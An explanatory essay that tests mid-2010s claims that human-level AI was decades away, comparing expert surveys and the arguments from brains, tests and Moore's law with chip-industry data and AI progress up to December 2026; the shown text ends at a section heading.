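# How mid-2010s arguments that advanced AI was decades away have held up

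## What was claimed between 2014 and 2017, and how to score it

Human-level AI is a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people can. In the mid-2010s, many AI researchers, along with journalists and the US government, held that such a system was at least decades away, and some said centuries. They were responding to people who thought it might come soon. In 2014, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates issued their own warnings. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and some in Silicon Valley took the match as a sign that thinking machines were on the way.

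The sceptics gave reasons as well as dates. Three reasons recur: transistors were nearly as small as physics allows, nobody understood how the brain produces intelligence, and no machine could pass a test of conversation or common sense. Most of the dates are still in the future, but ten years is long enough to check the reasons.

### Two short statements of the case

The *New York Times* reporter John Markoff (2016) wrote a short article, *When Is the Singularity?*, to correct the misconception that computers would outstrip human abilities within many readers' lifetimes. The "singularity" is the supposed point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and keeps pulling further ahead. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, had written in 1993 that this would happen between 2005 and 2030, and the AI researcher Ray Kurzweil had predicted it for 2045. Markoff replied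 that nobody had shown scientific evidence for such an event and that the great majority of AI researchers doubted it.

Markoff made three arguments. First, biologists did not yet understand the basic mechanisms of biological intelligence, so computers had no good model of it to simulate. Second, AI researchers had a long history of promising too much. In the early 1960s John McCarthy, who named the field, told the Pentagon, which funded his work, that a machine as intelligent as a person was ten years off. In 1958 the *Times* itself had reported that the Navy would have a "thinking machine" in about a year for about $100,000. Third, Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, seemed to be "on the verge of stalling" because transistors would soon consist of handfuls of atoms, which Markoff took as further evidence that there would be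 "no quick path to thinking machines."

The history of broken promises about AI is a good reason to discount an optimist's date. But an argument from that history doesn't identify which obstacle remains or how long it will last, so later events can hardly contradict it. They could more easily contradict the claims about the brain and about transistors.

Gary Marcus, then a professor of psychology at New York University, had made a related case a year earlier in *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon* (Marcus 2015), an essay for the website Edge. He granted that silicon could think in principle, but wrote that machines had advanced exponentially only at narrow jobs such as chess and route-finding. Five decades of work on broad intelligence had, in his view, brought scarcely more than linear progress, even as memory and processor speed grew spectacularly. He judged smartphone assistants only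 modestly better than ELIZA, a conversation program from the mid-1960s. He doubted that more computing power or data would close the gap, and bet that AI would have to wait until people understood what evolution had built into the human brain. As evidence, he named tests that no machine could then pass, including an eighth-grade science exam.

Marcus's and Markoff's arguments are hard to reconcile. Marcus thought that half a century of faster chips had produced very little intelligence. If he was right, the end of Moore's law should hardly have mattered. Markoff's argument, read narrowly, doesn't conflict with this. He wrote that the idea of the singularity depended on Moore's law, so a stall would weaken Kurzweil's case. But he also treated the stall as evidence about when thinking machines would come, which assumes that computing power matters a good deal. The many people who cited both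 arguments were relying on two different accounts of what makes AI improve.

### The dates

The most quoted numbers came from Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers with long records of significant work. Etzioni asked when we would achieve superintelligence, which he defined, following Bostrom, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". *Etzioni 2016 survey*, by AI Impacts, gives the wording and results. Of the 80 Fellows who answered (41%), none chose "in the next 10 years", 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose "in more than 25 years", and 25% chose "never".

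Some Fellows added comments, which Brown (2016) reported in *A.I. Experts* for the news site Inverse. One wrote that AI was competing with millions of years of evolution of the human brain. Another thought superintelligence would take "centuries most likely", "but not never". A Fellow who expected it in 2042 would have ticked the same box, "more than 25 years". Superintelligence is also a higher bar than human-level AI, so a Fellow could expect machines to match people by 2035 and still give that answer without contradiction.

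Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September. He called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few of the people who should know considered AI a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016) replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, and he did consider AI a threat.

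The two men pointed out that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked his respondents about threats. More than half of the respondents in Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or catastrophic for humanity. The dates in the two surveys did not conflict, since more than half of Bostrom's respondents also thought it would take more than 25 years for the chance of human-level AI to reach 50%. The two men added that Etzioni's headline could as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

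In a published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He defended his article as an offer of data, and wrote of the remaining differences that "time will tell." Dafoe and Russell made the stronger argument, because Etzioni's one question was about how distant the danger was, and people can still worry about a danger they think is distant. His figures record what 80 senior researchers expected.

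The White House gave a similar timeline in October 2016, in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The Council defined "General AI" as a notional future system that behaves at least as intelligently as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, which is nearly the same as human-level AI. It reported a consensus among private-sector experts, which its own technology committee shared, that such a system would not exist "for at least decades". The cover letter gave a more exact forecast, calling machines with broad intelligence comparable to or above that of humans "very unlikely" in the next 20 years.

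The consensus was looser than it sounded, since in a footnote to the same sentence the Council said expert opinion ranged from 2030, then only 14 years away, to centuries later. The Council also advised that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy, but the reason it gave was that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified.

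The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, collected several other official statements to the same effect in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery told the White House that most experts thought superintelligence was "decades away", and that it might never come. In an interview with *Wired*, President Obama spoke of "three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are".

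Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, doubted the singularity. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) argued that machine intelligence would not run away exponentially, because thinking faster is not the same as thinking better and learning programs often reach a ceiling on a task that tweaking cannot raise. Yet he gave one of the earlier dates for superhuman intelligence, "just 30 or 40 years" away, and said that many of his colleagues predicted the same.

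The next year, IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) contained the widest spread of forecasts. The magazine's editors asked a range of technologists when computers would be as capable as the brain, and several of them answered a different question. Marcus gave 20 to 50 years for machines that read, comprehend and reason about new situations as fluently as people. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who then chaired Rethink Robotics, changed the question to when machines would be "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans", and answered well over 100 years. Most people don't include consciousness in their definition of human-level AI, and there is no agreed way to detect it in a machine, so it may never be possible to score Brooks's forecast.

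| Who | What was to arrive | Forecast | When it falls due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Etzioni's survey, 0% of answers | Superintelligence | Within 10 years | March 2026 |
| Etzioni's survey, 7.5% | Superintelligence | In 10 to 25 years | 2026 to 2041 |
| Etzioni's survey, 67.5% | Superintelligence | In more than 25 years | 2041 |
| Etzioni's survey, 25% | Superintelligence | Never | No date |
| Walsh, 2016 | Superhuman intelligence | In 30 or 40 years | 2046 to 2056 |
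| White House cover letter, 2016 | Broad intelligence equal to or above human | Very unlikely within 20 years | 2036 |
| Marcus, 2017 | Reading and reasoning as fluent as people's | In 20 to 50 years | 2037 to 2067 |
| Brooks, 2017 | Machines as intelligent and as conscious as humans | In well over 100 years | After 2117 |
| Robin Hanson, author of *The Age of Em*, 2017 | Computers as capable as the brain | About a century if people learn to copy brains into software, otherwise two to four centuries | About 2117, or 2217 to 2417 |
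| Kurzweil, 2017 | Machines that match people where people still lead | By 2029 | 2029 |

Almost none of the dates in the last column have arrived. The answer "more than 25 years", given in 2016, cannot be confirmed until 2041. Only the answer of superintelligence within ten years can be scored already, and the Fellows were right not to give it. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers for forecasts about particular tasks, and those forecasts are easier to check.

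A forecast that advanced AI is decades away can also be proven wrong before its date if advanced AI arrives early, and some people in the industry say it already has.

### What AI can do in December 2026

The leading systems are language models, neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to answer, reason and act. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, a model from the company Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, doubt that such proofs give people any insight, but they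 list earlier results: an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture disproved in May, a proof of the Navier-Stokes problem in September, and hundreds of further open questions answered in October. In software, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a March estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a human engineer about 12 hours, with an error range of 5 to 66 hours. By November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that such abilities were still rising fast and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that their employer, the nonprofit METR, also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable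 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including the two strongest, real work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

People disagree about whether this amounts to human-level AI, more commonly called "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Walsh replied in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI,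 because a gifted mathematician had guided the work for months. Neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition or a test, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that no generally accepted test exists.

If Brockman is right, the White House forecast failed within ten years, but on Walsh's view it still stands. The verdict on the dates therefore depends on how a word is defined, while the scoring of the reasons does not.

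### Scoring the reasons

Markoff and Marcus both made what one can call bottleneck arguments: AI progress will be slow because one needed thing is scarce, missing or near its limit. An argument of this kind has two parts that can fail separately. The premise is the factual claim it starts from, such as "transistors will soon stop shrinking". The link is the step from the premise to the conclusion that AI will be slow. Four questions then apply to every case:

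1. Was the premise true?
2. Did the link hold?
3. What did the argument imply for the years from 2016 to 2026?
4. What happened in those years?

A made-up example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose someone wrote in 2016 that trade through a certain port would barely grow for decades because the harbour was too shallow for the new, larger ships. The premise is that the harbour is too shallow, and the link is that trade can grow only if larger ships call. The argument implies that the port would handle about as much cargo in 2026 as in 2016. Suppose that by 2026 the harbour is still as shallow, but cargo has tripled because the owners ran more small ships and opened a railway. The premise was true and the link failed. The small ships and the railway are workarounds, which are other ways to get what the bottleneck was supposed to block. We can tell in 2026 that the link failed, without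 knowing what the port will look like in 2050. If cargo had instead stayed flat because of a long strike, the forecast would have come true, but that would not be evidence for the link.

The third question needs care because the sceptics seldom wrote down what they expected of the next ten years. Markoff's "no quick path" commits him to very little, and it would be unfair to attribute a precise forecast to him in hindsight. His argument is best read as making only a mild prediction, that if the limits of transistors were going to hold AI back, some slowing should have shown by now.

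Some forecasters named their own signs to watch for. Researchers told the White House that General AI might be approaching if a robot could match a person at the full range of routine housecleaning, or if a single method came to handle tasks that had needed several, according to the resulting report, which MIRI quotes. Etzioni later published a list of warning signs, which the Effective Altruism Forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises. It includes fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and success on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve easily by common sense. Such signs are more useful than a date because we can check for them while the forecaster is still around to discuss them.

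In the White House report, the National Science and Technology Council observed that each use of narrow AI, meaning AI for one kind of job such as translation or image recognition, seemed to need its own methods, and that this had made it infeasible to generalise any one solution into broad intelligence. The link from this premise to the conclusion was that the same obstacle would keep narrow and general AI far apart, which implied that AI in 2026 would still be a collection of separate tools. AI is now much less fragmented than the Council expected. The same kind of network writes software, proves theorems and operates a computer, and its training starts from the narrow task of predicting text. The premise was a fair description of 2016, but the link failed, whatever one calls the newer systems.

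The three recurring reasons each have a premise, a link from that premise to AI progress, and a prediction that follows from the two. In the argument from chips, the premise is that transistors would soon stop shrinking, and the link is that AI improves quickly only while chips do. Together they implied that after 2016 the computing power available to developers would grow more slowly, and that AI would improve more slowly as a result.

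The premise of the argument from the brain is that nobody understood how the brain produces intelligence. The link is that engineers must understand human intelligence before they can build intelligent machines. So without a breakthrough in neuroscience, the machines of 2026 should have been about as narrow as those of 2016.

The link in the argument from failed tests needs the most careful scoring. Nobody disputed that the machines of 2015 failed the tests Marcus named. He inferred that they failed because they lacked something that bigger machines and more data would not supply. He expected machines to pass eventually, so a pass alone does not refute him, and the score depends on how they passed. The link failed if a larger model of much the same kind passed, but Marcus was right if passing had to wait until researchers worked out what evolution put into the human mind and built that in.

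## The claim that the end of Moore's law would slow AI

When Markoff wrote in 2016 that Moore's law was about to stall, much of the chip industry agreed with him. But people used "Moore's law" to mean several trends. Some had ended years earlier and others are still continuing in 2026, so the premise has to be judged separately for each one.

### How shrinking made chips faster, until heat got in the way

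A transistor is an electrical switch. The voltage on its gate controls whether current flows through a channel, and a chip calculates by turning billions of these switches on and off. Manufacturers spent decades making the gate shorter and everything around it smaller. Moore's law describes only one result of this shrinking: more transistors fit on a chip.

For a long time, shrinking transistors also made each one faster without making the chip hotter. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* credits the explanation to a 1974 paper that Robert Dennard of IBM co-wrote. Engineers call the pattern Dennard scaling. Suppose they divide every dimension of a transistor, and its supply voltage, by the same number k.

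- The transistor's capacitance, which is the charge it has to move for each volt, falls by a factor of k.
- It can switch k times as fast.
- The energy of each switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls by k³.
- Power is energy per switch times switches per second, so it falls by k².
- The area of the transistor also falls by k². That means k² times as many fit in the same space, and the power per square millimetre stays the same.

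With k at about 1.4, one generation of shrinking gave twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, on a chip that ran no hotter.

By the early 2000s, engineers could no longer cut the supply voltage in step with the size of transistors. ITRS's *More Moore* (2015) puts the end of this scaling at the "130-nanometre" generation of chips (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). ITRS is the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, a joint forecast that chip companies used to coordinate their research. A transistor switches off gradually, and cutting its current tenfold takes about 60 millivolts of gate voltage, however small the transistor is. If the supply voltage is too low, the transistor can't turn fully off and leaks current all the time.

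With the voltage fixed, the energy of each switch falls by a factor of k instead of k³. A transistor that switches k times as fast then uses as much power as the old one. Since k² times as many fit in the same space, each generation would double the heat per square millimetre. Manufacturers responded by holding clock speeds roughly level. They also had to leave part of the chip idle at any moment, because the number of logic gates doubled with each generation while the power budget stayed fixed. Tom Conte, who co-led an effort by the engineers' society IEEE to rethink computing, dated the change to 2005. In an interview quoted by HPCwire, he said that since then "we've been getting more transistors but they're really not all that much better."

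By 2016, the more valuable half of what people called Moore's law had been over for about a decade. AI had still improved a good deal in that time, which was perhaps a reason for sceptics to be more cautious about claiming that the end of the other half would slow it.

### What the industry forecast in 2016

In February 2016 the science writer Mitchell Waldrop reported in *Nature* that the chip industry was about to stop organising its research around Moore's law. Paolo Gargini, who chaired the industry's roadmap group, told him that even with an all-out effort, manufacturers could shrink features only to two or three nanometres, about ten atoms across, by the early 2020s. At that size quantum effects would probably make a transistor too unreliable to use.

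The roadmap came out that July. MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016) summarised its forecast that by 2021 it would no longer make economic sense to shrink silicon transistors. The magazine concluded that Moore's law was "grinding to a halt". Intel had already delayed its next generation of chips from 2016 to 2017 and had warned that conventional silicon transistors could keep shrinking for only another five years. The roadmap was the last in its series, and according to *Looking to the Future* the industry planned to replace it with a more general one for devices and whole systems.

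The roadmap group's forecast was narrower than the headlines suggested. It showed gate length levelling off in 2021, mostly because of cost. SemiWiki explained that manufacturers could still build transistors with gates shorter than 10 nanometres, but at a price that made it hard to see why they would. Another reason was that below about 10 nanometres, electrons start to tunnel through the channel, which makes the transistor harder to turn off.

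Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) noted that manufacturers would probably still increase density by layering transistors vertically. ITRS also expected a new transistor shape after 2020, called gate-all-around, in which the gate surrounds the channel and so controls the current better. It expected the scaling of conventional transistors to become ineffective or very costly only after 2030. The full ITRS document suggested that shrinking would get harder and more expensive, but that progress would continue for another ten or fifteen years.

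### The record on transistors

Manufacturers kept advancing their chip processes after 2021. The most advanced process in large-scale production in 2026 is the "2-nanometre" process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading chips, and it uses gate-all-around transistors. Sohail's *TSMC’s 2nm Production Is In Full Swing* (2026) reported that by July one plant was producing 20,000 wafers a month (a wafer is the disc of silicon from which a manufacturer cuts chips). MADBOXPC's *TSMC acelera el despliegue de su proceso de 2 nm* (2026) reported that the process brought in 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue at the time, and that customers had submitted four times as many finished designs for it as for the 3-nanometre generation. In September Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek all announced phone chips that use it, according to 鉅亨網's *#2奈米 新聞*. The same page reports that in December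 the Japanese company Rapidus postponed its own 2-nanometre chips for AI data centres by about a year, to fiscal 2028 or later, a sign of how hard this work has become.

The names of these processes do not indicate physical size. SemiWiki noted that the "16-nanometre" and "14-nanometre" phone chips of 2016 had gates about 34 nanometres long. Engineers usually estimate that the gates of today's leading chips are between 10 and 20 nanometres long. Strictly, the 2021 forecast was only about gate length, and on that the roadmap group was close to right.

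Transistor density has kept rising, but by less with each generation. The roadmap lists what the industry wanted from each new generation, at intervals of two to three years. IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026) gives TSMC's comparable figures for A14, a process planned for 2028, against its current N2P, an improved version of the 2-nanometre process.

| Gain from one generation to the next | ITRS target, 2015 | TSMC's A14 against N2P |
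| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed for the same energy or power | More than 30% higher | Up to 14% higher |
| Energy or power for the same speed | More than 50% lower | Up to 23% lower |
| Density | At least 2 times (area more than halved) | 1.28 times, for on-chip memory |

The density row is a little unfair to TSMC, because memory cells have been harder to shrink than the circuits that do calculations. But the other two rows also show that a new generation now delivers about half of what the industry used to demand.

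Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most used for AI, show how the number of transistors per chip has grown. A GPU does many simple calculations at the same time, which suits both computer graphics and neural networks. *Looking to the Future* gives 15 billion transistors for the P100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2016. Nvidia gives 208 billion for the B200 of 2024, about 14 times as many, which is close to the 16 times that Moore's law would have given by doubling every two years. However, the B200 is two pieces of silicon joined together, each as large as the equipment can print. Each piece has about 7 times as many transistors as the P100, partly because it is larger, so the doubling time for a single piece of silicon has risen from two years to nearly three.

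Cost per transistor has fared worse. ITRS assumed that each generation would raise the cost of a wafer by less than 25% while halving the area a chip needs, making the same chip 35 to 40% cheaper. According to IT之家, TSMC's wafer prices are expected to rise by as much as 20% in 2027 alone. If memory density improves 1.28-fold from one process to the next, each bit of memory becomes more expensive when the wafer price rises by more than 28%. Wafer prices also reflect demand for AI chips and TSMC's strong market position, so they are an imperfect measure of what a transistor costs to make. But buyers can no longer count on a new process to make the same chip much cheaper.

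The sceptics' premise has therefore held up fairly well. Gate length levelled off roughly when the industry said it would, each generation of transistors now brings much smaller gains and savings, and the two-year doubling has slowed. But transistors did not stop improving around 2021, as headlines had predicted.

### Where a thousandfold gain came from

The argument from this premise to slow AI progress relies on two assumptions: that AI needs rapidly growing amounts of computing, and that computing can grow rapidly only while transistors shrink rapidly. The first has held up well. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) describes the story of AI progress as "dominated by scale". The second was wrong, and Nvidia's chips are the clearest evidence.

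Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, compared about ten years of the company's GPUs in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally 2023), a talk at the Hot Chips conference. The K20X of 2012 could do about 4 trillion operations a second of the kind needed to run a neural network. The H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time of the talk, could do 4,000 trillion. Dally divided this thousandfold gain into four factors: 16 × 12.5 × 2.5 × 2 = 1,000.

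**Number formats (16 times).** A neural network is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, that it multiplies by its inputs. Chips used to store each number in 32 binary digits, or bits. According to StatNano (2023), researchers found that many calculations were just as accurate with less precise numbers. Nvidia went down to 16 bits with the P100 and to 8 bits for some of the work on the H100. The energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so going from 32 bits to 8 cuts it about sixteenfold. Measurements that Dally showed for one older manufacturing process agree with this. Multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers took 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and multiplying two 8-bit ones took 0.2.

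**Complex instructions (12.5 times).** Before a chip can multiply anything, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and load the numbers. In Dally's example, this overhead uses about 30 picojoules, while the multiply-and-add that follows uses 1.5. Nvidia's engineers therefore added instructions that each multiply whole blocks of numbers. The overhead per instruction is about the same, but it covers so much more arithmetic that for one such instruction it adds only 16% to the energy of the calculation.

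Better transistors contributed a factor of 2.5 to the gain. Over the period, Nvidia moved from a 28-nanometre manufacturing process to a 5-nanometre one, with two others in between.

**Sparsity (2 times).** After training, many of a network's weights are zero or close to it, and multiplying by zero wastes computation. Developers can often remove half of the weights with no loss of accuracy. Starting with the A100, the H100's predecessor, Nvidia built circuits that skip two weights in every group of four, which doubles the speed if the developer has removed weights in that pattern.

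The factors multiply, so the fair way to compare them is to count doublings. A thousandfold gain is almost exactly ten doublings, of which number formats account for four, complex instructions for 3.6, the manufacturing process for 1.3 and sparsity for one. By this measure, better transistors contributed about 13% of the gain.

The following year, Dally updated the calculation for a US National Academies workshop. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) reported a 5,000-fold gain over the twelve years up to the B200.

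| Source of the gain | Factor by 2023 | Share of the doublings | Factor by 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number formats | 16 | 40% | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 13% | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% | 2 |
| Larger area of silicon | not counted | not counted | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 4,800 |

The contribution from the number format doubled because the B200 can work with 4-bit numbers. The manufacturing process's share of the speedup stayed at 13%. Energy efficiency rose by a factor of 1,250, less than speed did, so the newest chip draws about four times as much power as the one from 2012.

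These numbers warrant some caution. Dally works for Nvidia, which sells the chips and has an interest in crediting its own engineers more than TSMC's. The figures are also peak speeds. An unpruned network gets no benefit from sparsity, so its gain is 500-fold rather than thousandfold.

A more serious problem is that the factors are not independent. The circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers need a lot of transistors, and Nvidia could fit them on the chip only because the manufacturing process kept improving. The K20X had about 7 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion. If we attribute that whole elevenfold increase to the process, its share of the doublings rises from 13% to about 35%, and somewhat higher if we also attribute the faster clock speeds to it, so the 13% is best read as a lower bound. A large part of the gain still came from using transistors differently, which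 the sceptics had left out.

AI chips improved faster after the industry announced that transistors would stop shrinking than before. By Dally's figures, speed rose about fivefold from the K20X in 2012 to the P100 in 2016, and then about 190-fold from the P100 to the H100.

### Did buyers benefit?

Price-performance, meaning how much computing a dollar of hardware buys, is a better test than speed, because a faster chip is less useful if it costs proportionally more. Epoch AI compared the P100 with Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025. The GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance and costs about 5.5 times as much after adjusting for inflation, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing. Doubling every two years would have produced about a 23-fold increase over the nine years between the two chips.

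This comparison is stricter than Dally's because Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement. By Dally's count, the B200 does about 940 times as many operations per second as the P100, but the B200's figure is for 4-bit numbers and the P100's is for 16-bit ones. Dividing by four to adjust for this gives about 240, which is close to Epoch AI's figure for the GB300.

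Starting from the P100 does make the gain look larger than starting from its successor, the V100. The P100 was the last of Nvidia's leading AI chips without instructions for multiplying whole blocks of numbers, and the V100 was six times as fast by Dally's count. Epoch AI's other estimate avoids this problem by averaging over all the AI chips that companies bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. On that measure, price-performance grew by 49% a year, with a likely range of 36 to 66%. The old rate of Moore's law, doubling every two years, is 41% a year, so AI hardware has kept pace with it and perhaps improved slightly faster.

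Price-performance hardly moved from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to a new generation of chips. These figures also understate the improvement because the prices include Nvidia's profit margins. Google's TPU v6e, which Google designed mostly for its own use, delivers more than twice as much computing per dollar as the average purchase, partly because Google pays the procurement cost rather than a market price.

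### More chips and more money

Better hardware explains only a minor part of the growth in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to Epoch AI's figures from November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a rough estimate that compute per dollar has grown about 1.4-fold a year, mainly because of better chips.

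Now suppose that hardware had stopped improving altogether in 2020, and that developers had still increased their spending at the same pace.

- With hardware gains, six years of growth gives 5⁶, or about 15,600 times as much training compute.
- Without them, it gives 3.5⁶, or about 1,800 times as much.

The difference is a factor of 8.5, which at a growth rate of 5 times a year is a delay of only about 16 months. Developers at the end of 2026 would have been training models of the size they actually trained in the middle of 2025.

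Even this overstates the possible effect on AI, because the sceptics' premise was about transistors, not hardware in general. If shrinking transistors accounts for between 13% and 35% of hardware progress, as the two readings of Dally's breakdown suggest, a complete halt to shrinking in 2020 would have left developers with roughly half to three-quarters of the training compute they have now. That estimate is crude, since it applies shares of gains in speed to a trend in cost. The bigger assumption is that spending would have grown just as fast. Companies might have spent less if each dollar had bought less compute, or more to make up for it.

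Developers mostly spent the extra money on using more chips at once, for longer. Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three parts, with median estimates of 1.69 times a year from the number of chips, 1.53 times from the length of training runs and 1.41 times from the speed of each chip. Measured in doublings, chip speed accounts for a little over a quarter of the three parts' combined growth. The three parts multiply to slightly less than the measured total of 4.2 times a year because some models lack data on one or more of them. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares a 2016 Google project that used 800 GPUs with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 language model that used 16,384. The largest known AI data centre in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing power equal to about 1.5 million H100s.

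This was possible because training a neural network divides well among many machines. The arithmetic consists largely of multiplications that can happen at the same time, so two chips can do nearly twice the work of one if the connection between them is fast enough. The end of Dennard scaling was a serious loss for the many ordinary programs in which each step has to wait for the one before, because they depend on how fast a single processor runs. Even the largest training runs in 2016 were cheap compared with what big technology companies could afford, so companies could spend much more on training even if transistors stopped improving.

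The argument implied that computing power for AI would grow more slowly after 2016, but growth did not slow. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown by a factor of about 4.4 a year since 2010, mostly because of increased spending, and its estimates for the periods since 2018 and since 2020 are close to that or higher. In a 2024 talk, Dally independently estimated a factor of 3.8 a year from 2012 to 2024. At 4.4 a year, training compute grows by a factor of about 2.7 million in ten years, compared with 32 if it doubled every two years.

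Epoch AI's decision to exclude AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero from its trend for the largest models favours this conclusion. These two successors of the program that beat Lee Sedol used far more computing than anything else of their time, largely to play simulated games against themselves. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower after 2017, but the apparent slowdown would reflect two unusual Go programs more than the supply of chips.

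### Getting more out of the same computing

Researchers have also found ways to get the same results from less computing, which doesn't directly depend on transistors. To measure how quickly this happens, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the prices of running language models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and late 2025. They estimated that, for the models offering the best value, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

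Some of that drop came from cheaper hardware and some from companies cutting their margins. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition keeps their price close to the cost of running them. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they found a remaining improvement of about 3 times a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Hardware was improving by about 1.4 times a year, so algorithms contributed roughly three times as many doublings as hardware did.

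The estimate covers only a year and a half, and the rate of decline varied widely. On one science test, the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The estimate also concerns the cost of running a model, so it can't properly be multiplied by the growth in training compute. However, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes a more recent finding, from November 2026, that is consistent with the estimate. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

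### What people replied at the time

Some people saw the weak point in the argument early. In June 2017 IEEE Spectrum asked Jürgen Schmidhuber, the scientific director of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, when computers would be as capable as the brain. He answered "Soon", even though he said that Moore's law had recently broken. He argued that an older trend mattered more, in which computing had become roughly ten times cheaper every five years since Konrad Zuse built the first working program-controlled computer 75 years earlier. Over 75 years, that trend gives a factor of 10¹⁵, which matches his statement that hardware had become about a million billion times faster for the same price.

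Zuse's machine predates the microchip, so the trend had already continued through several complete changes in how people build computers, which was a good reason to expect it to continue through another. It has held up fairly well since. The 37-fold improvement from the P100 to the GB300 is about 7.5 times every five years, a little short of Schmidhuber's ten. He was right about the link, and any reader could have checked his grounds for it in 2017. But his "Soon" also depended on whether cheap computing was enough to make machines as capable as people, which is a separate question.

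The summer before, MIT Technology Review had described a more specific workaround. The same article that announced the end of shrinking told readers to expect chips that specialise in certain tasks, "such as graphics processing or artificial intelligence", instead of being good at everything. Nvidia then specialised its chips in this way. More than three-quarters of the doublings in Dally's breakdown come from short number formats and instructions for multiplying blocks of numbers, which would be little use in a word processor. ITRS had also mentioned doing more work in parallel as a way to improve performance with limited power.

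A third idea, stacking transistors in layers, received more attention at the time but has mattered less so far. Vice's *Moore's Law Is About To Be Reborn* focused on it, while warning that heat is harder to remove from a stack. Manufacturers now routinely stack memory chips, and AI processors depend on them. But Nvidia expanded the B200's computing circuits by placing two pieces of silicon side by side rather than stacking them.

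### Premise mostly true, link false

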